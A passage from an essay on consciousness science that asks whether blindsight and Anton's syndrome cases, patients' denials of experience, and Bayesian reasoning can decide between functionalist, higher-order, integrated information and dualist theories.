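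Block thinks researchers can escape this circle by looking for the theory that best explains all the evidence, including evidence other than reports. Astronomers face a similar difficulty when repeated measurements of the moon's diameter disagree. They can work out how much of the variation is error by modelling its possible sources and testing the models, even though the tests also rely on measurement. Similarly, a theory of the neural basis of experience might explain so much about healthy people that it would be reasonable to trust it over a patient's denial. The theory would need support from outside the disputed cases because, as Phillips points out, some theories of consciousness rest partly on evidence from blindsight and neglect.

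No theory yet has enough support to settle whether a person can have an experience they sincerely deny. G.K. is probably the best candidate, because his brain responds so strongly to the face he says he can't see. But nobody has found a reason, independent of what he says, to favour the explanation in which he experiences the face over the two in which he doesn't.

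## Can the cases decide between rival theories of consciousness?

With a well-supported theory of consciousness, we could decide whether to believe G.K. when he denies seeing a face. Patients like him can help us choose between theories only if the theories predict different things, and the main theories can all explain why someone with blindsight guesses correctly and says that he sees nothing.

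### Five explanations of the same patients

According to global workspace theory, specialised processes in the brain compete to get their information into a small shared workspace, from which it reaches all the other processes. Information is conscious when the brain broadcasts it in this way. The theory is functionalist, though *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that some people think it explains only access consciousness.

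*The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) applies the theory to people who have lost V1. Their remaining visual areas can process enough information for a correct guess, but the activity is too weak or too isolated to trigger the sustained, brain-wide response that broadcasting requires. The theory does not settle whether blindsight is unconscious. Derrien and colleagues show that it fits both Phillips's view, on which the weak activity fails to reach the patient's criterion for reporting an experience, and the view that the activity stays in local circuits and is unconscious.

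Nagysomkuti Mertse and Müri (2022), in *Case Report*, use the same theory to explain Anton's syndrome in a man of 57. He had been blind in half of his visual field since an operation 35 years earlier, and then suddenly lost the other half. With V1 damaged on both sides, his brain had no signal indicating whether vision was present or absent. But the motion area V5 was probably still working on one side. Its weak signal had nothing to compete against, so it could have reached consciousness and suggested that his sight was intact. When asked what he saw, he had no details to give and made them up. He later recovered most of his sight, but insisted that he had never been blind and blamed his glasses. The explanation is speculative, and his thinking was so disordered at first that the disorder alone might explain the confabulation, though not the lasting denial.

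Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious only if the person represents themselves as being in it. *Reflective analysis on empirical theories in consciousness* explains that some versions treat this representation as a thought and others as a kind of perception. These theories are usually functionalist, because they make consciousness depend on which representations a system forms and how it uses them. In blindsight, a visual state guides the patient's guesses, but the patient does not represent themselves as seeing.

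In Anton's syndrome, the patient represents herself as seeing when there is no such visual state. Barojas-Alvarez, Longoria-Ibarrola and colleagues (2021) give this some support in *Anton syndrome after subarachnoid hemorrhage and delayed cerebral ischemia*, where they argue that damage to both occipital lobes is not enough to make people deny their blindness, and that damage to the right frontal and parietal lobes may also impair their ability to monitor their own minds. However, monitoring how well one sees is not obviously the same as representing a particular state of seeing. Higher-order theorists also disagree about what H. S. experienced. The philosopher David Rosenthal thinks a higher-order thought can be enough for conscious experience even if the state it is about does not exist. On his view, H. S. could have been right that she was having a visual experience.

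Integrated information theory ties experience to the way a system's physical parts constrain one another as a whole. It is not functionalist, because two systems can do all the same things and differ in this respect. On this theory, the visual processing behind a blindsight patient's correct guess may lie outside the large integrated system that supports the patient's ordinary experience. It may run through one-way circuits, which have no integrated information and so no experience, or it may belong to a small, separate system with its own experience, which the patient could never report.

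The theory also suggests why people may not notice a loss. Someone whose colour areas stop working loses the experience of colour and, with it, any grasp of what is missing. This does not explain why H. S. claimed to see an exercise book. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* describes this gap as general, because the theory does not explain how people know about their own experiences. The theory also starts from the certainty that one's own experience exists, yet it allows a person's beliefs about experience to differ completely from the experience itself, which makes it hard to see where the certainty comes from.

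Humphrey distinguishes perception, which is about the outside world, from sensation, which is about what is happening to the subject and how the subject feels about it. He thinks sensations began as bodily responses to stimuli, such as recoiling from red light, and that animals came to monitor these responses and later to make them only internally, in loops between the motor and sensory parts of the brain. He rejects theories that identify an experience with a physical brain state, and says sensations are ideas by which the brain represents its own response. His theory is broadly functionalist, because it depends on what the loops do and how the brain interprets them.

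Humphrey regards blindsight as perception without sensation. He used to assume that this meant vision without any consciousness, but he now thinks that someone can have information in a global workspace, and choose what to do with it, without any sensation. Old films of Helen show her pausing at an obstacle and leaning one way and then the other before choosing a path. Humphrey has also examined TN, and his description is quite unlike the account of TN walking down the corridor without knowing that he had avoided anything. TN reported no visual sensations anywhere, but he identified the colours of objects and commented on what he perceived without prompting. Humphrey suggests that most patients fail to recognise what they know about the blind side because normal vision on the other side dominates, whereas TN has no normal side.

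This is much closer to Block's superblindsighter than anything in the earlier reports. But the evidence that TN lacked sensations again comes from his own testimony, and someone who agrees with Phillips could reply that TN had some conscious vision but did not recognise it as such.

Humphrey's theory can explain Anton's syndrome in two ways. H. S. may have lost both perception and sensation but still believed she had them. Or the internal loop may have kept running without any signal from her eyes, in which case she had visual sensations but was wrong about their cause.

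Property dualists believe that experience is a property of the world in addition to its physical properties. In Chalmers's version, psychophysical laws tie experience to functional organisation, so he agrees with functionalists about when experience occurs but not about what it is. On this view, the man with blindsight has no experience of the line because the information is not available to him in the way the laws require. H. S. has false beliefs about her sight because the injury has damaged the process that produces such beliefs. A functionalist could accept both explanations without the reference to laws.

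### Evidence that should change nobody's mind

Bayes's theorem makes this precise. Let E be the observation that a patient guesses well, makes little other use of the information and says that he sees nothing. If F is functionalism and D is Chalmers's dualism, then

P(F | E) / P(D | E) = [P(F) / P(D)] × [P(E | F) / P(E | D)].

The last term is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours F. Suppose E has a probability of 0.8 on either theory. The ratio is then 0.8/0.8 = 1, so someone who was 60% confident in functionalism and 40% confident in dualism should not change those confidence levels. A hundred more such patients would make no difference, because the combined ratio would still be 1.

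An extra assumption about how patients report their experience can change the likelihood ratio between some theories. On a simple functionalist theory, being able to tell a stimulus apart from others is enough for experiencing it. A more demanding one also requires the information to be widely available. A blindsight patient who guesses correctly therefore experiences the stimulus if the simple theory is true, but not if the demanding one is. Suppose that a patient with no experience denies seeing anything with probability 0.9, and that a patient with a faint experience denies it with probability q. The patient's denial then favours the demanding theory by a ratio of 0.9/q.

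| How far we trust denials | q | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in the demanding theory, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all: patients deny faint experiences as readily as absent ones | 0.9 | 1 | 50% |
| A little | 0.45 | 2 | 67% |
| A great deal | 0.05 | 18 | 95% |

Phillips's view of patients' caution implies a high q. Michel and Lau think it is low, at least for faint, still stimuli. We cannot work out q from the denial itself, so two people can reason perfectly about the same patient and still disagree about what the case shows.

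Believing a patient who denies having an experience doesn't help us decide between functionalism and Chalmers's dualism, because both allow that he has none. It would help us decide between functionalism and a dualism on which no laws tie experience to function, so that experience comes and goes independently. If we don't rely on his denial, the likelihood ratio between these two theories is 1, because his functional organisation produces his words on either theory. If we believe him, he has lost the experience together with the free use of the information. Functionalists would expect this with a probability of, say, 0.9, while on the other theory the probability might be 0.5. The ratio is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 in favour of functionalism.

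Anyone who holds that experience varies independently of function would reject the assumption that people's reports of their experience are reliable. If the theory is true, experience also varies independently of what people say, so there is no reason to trust their reports.

### The circle

The same difficulty affects anyone trying to discover how experience and function are related. To say that a patient perceives something unconsciously, researchers need a criterion for conscious perception. Any criterion they can apply in a laboratory is based on something the patient does, such as reporting, guessing or betting, so choosing one already assumes a link between experience and that function.

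How often GY counts as conscious of stimuli in his blind field depends heavily on whether the criterion is report or discrimination. In the experiment that matched his two visual fields for accuracy, he reported seeing the stimuli in his blind field on 3% of trials, so by the criterion of report he was almost never conscious of them. But he was right on 79% of trials. If he guessed at random whenever he perceived nothing, he must have perceived the stimuli on about 58% of trials (58% plus half of the remaining 42% is 79%), so by the criterion of discrimination he was conscious of them more often than not.

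A researcher who uses reports to decide which trials involved experience will find that experience goes with the ability to report. This doesn't test the link, because the researcher sorted the trials by report before the analysis, so no trial could count against it. The same problem arises if the researcher uses discrimination instead.

In *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, Phillips argues that more careful experiments will not solve this problem. He is replying to François Stockart and colleagues, who recommended ways to improve research on unconscious processing. He imagines that every laboratory follows their advice. Researchers would collect both reports and measures of performance, keep "brief glimpse" separate from "unaware", include trials with no stimulus and run enough trials to detect even a slight sensitivity. They would then agree about a few more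 cases of weak experience, but they would still find people who beat chance while reporting little or no awareness, as Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow did in 1885. Researchers would not be able to tell from these methods whether those people had processed the stimulus unconsciously or had an experience they did not report.

Phillips thinks the disagreement between sensory and cognitive theories is even harder to resolve. On sensory theories, activity in the visual areas can be enough for experience, whereas on cognitive theories, such as global workspace theory, frontal and parietal areas must also take part. Brain scans have shown activity in part of the frontal cortex in type 2 blindsight but not in type 1, as a cognitive theorist would expect. A sensory theorist can answer that this activity helps people report an experience but is not needed to have one. Similarly, many people busy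 with a demanding task fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. Kim and Chong explain that some theorists think these people do see the gorilla and then forget it.

Recurrent processing theory, a sensory theory, may fit more than one view of blindsight. It holds that signals first pass forward through the visual areas unconsciously, and that experience arises when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. Losing V1 disrupts this feedback, so the theory seems to support the view that blindsight is unconscious vision. But Derrien and colleagues point out that if some feedback loops survive elsewhere, a patient might have experiences that he cannot report. The theory could then fit Phillips's view too.

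### Can many imperfect measures replace a neutral one?

The best reply to Phillips is that scientists often make progress without a neutral criterion. People once recognised acids by their sour taste and by how they changed the colour of plant dyes. Neither test defined an acid, but the properties tended to occur together, and chemists eventually explained why. They could then call something an acid even if it did not taste sour. Some philosophers, including Tim Bayne and Nicholas Shea, hope to treat consciousness the same way, as a natural kind, and to correct our tests for it as we learn what connects its signs.

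Thorat and Chopra want to combine reports with other evidence, such as bets, judgements of similarity, corrections of mistakes and bodily responses. All of these can mislead, but not all for the same reasons. A patient who is reluctant to say "I saw it" may still be willing to correct a mistake. If several measures change together whenever people report awareness, even when accuracy stays the same, a single underlying state may be the best explanation. Such evidence could also help determine q. For instance, if a patient's pupils, bets and corrections on trials where he denies seeing anything resembled those of healthy people on blank trials, it would be harder to believe that he was hiding a faint experience.

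If several measures of consciousness showed the same pattern, that would count as evidence, even though no single measure could settle the matter. But the measures may disagree. The blindsight patient GY bet as readily on his blind field as on his sighted one, but less accurately. Before we can say whether he is partly conscious or unconscious of stimuli in his blind field, we need to know which signs matter most. Chemists could set taste aside as a sign of acidity because they had a theory that explained the other properties of acids, and consciousness research has no theory with that kind of support. Phillips is therefore probably right that better measurements alone will not bring agreement. They can still make some theories harder to defend, particularly those that predict that certain abilities will be kept or lost together.

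### Fletcher's case against dualism

Fletcher (2020), in *The challenge presented by dissociations and synaesthesia*, argues that blindsight and similar conditions count against the dualism of Chalmers and Bayne. He calls the conditions "dissociations", meaning that some function survives without acknowledged awareness. He mainly argues against the view, which he attributes to both philosophers, that perception is always conscious. He thinks the patients show that this view is false. Higher-order theories, by contrast, readily allow for unconscious perception.

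Fletcher also thinks blindsight patients threaten Chalmers's coherence principle. If information in the blind field is available for controlling behaviour and speech but the patient has no experience of it, the principle is false. Fletcher reports two of Chalmers's replies. One is that blindsight may be a degraded form of normal vision, and the other is that we cannot say for certain whether it involves experience. Fletcher thinks newer experiments have weakened both replies.

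Chalmers has a simpler answer that depends on neither reply, namely that a forced guess involves too little availability for the principle to predict an experience. Fletcher himself accepts that the full range of functions is impaired in all of these conditions. TN, as Humphrey describes him, would be a better example, because unprompted comments on colours involve a good deal of availability. Chalmers would then have to say either that TN had some experience of colour or that experience requires more availability than TN had.

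Fletcher also challenges the unity thesis, the claim that a person's experiences at any one time are necessarily unified. Chalmers and Bayne argue that this thesis is incompatible with higher-order theories, so undermining it would remove one of their objections to those theories. But unconscious perception does not undermine it. If GY does not experience a grating, he has no experience of it that could be separate from his other experiences. Fletcher also discusses people whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected, and who can respond correctly to things they are not aware of. If those responses reflect experiences that one hemisphere has and the other lacks, they count against the unity thesis, but they are not evidence of unconscious perception.

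### Which functions, and which duplicates?

Patients can still help us find out which functions accompany experience and which accompany the belief that one has it. Carota, Bianchini and colleagues (2013), in *The “Altitudinal Anton’s Syndrome”*, describe a 69-year-old man who was blind in the upper half of his visual field after a stroke and angrily denied that anything was wrong. He did not respond deliberately to anything shown there. But he reacted faster to something in the lower half if the same thing had first appeared in the blind half, so his brain was processing what he could not see. Carota and colleagues suggest that people may deny this kind of blindness only if they have some blindsight and damage to the right hemisphere.

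Researchers could test this by comparing people who have similar damage to the visual cortex but differ in whether any visual signals survive and whether the right frontal and parietal lobes are damaged. If people with no surviving signals denied their blindness as often as people with some, Nagysomkuti Mertse and Müri's explanation of their patient could not apply generally. If the right-hemisphere damage made no difference, Barojas-Alvarez and colleagues would have less reason to blame a failure of self-monitoring. Either result would tell us something about how people come to believe they see.

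No result of this kind could show that functionalism is true and dualism false. Whatever function turns out to go with experience, a functionalist can say that experience *is* that function, and a dualist can say that a law of nature connects them. Even if Fletcher is right and the evidence favours higher-order theories over Chalmers's coherence principle, a dualist could adopt a new law, on which experience arises whenever someone represents themselves as being in a mental state.

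Integrated information theory and functionalism differ over whether a silicon system with exactly the same functional organisation as a sighted person would have the same conscious experience. Such a system could exist in our world, but no patient is one, so the cases cannot settle the disagreement.
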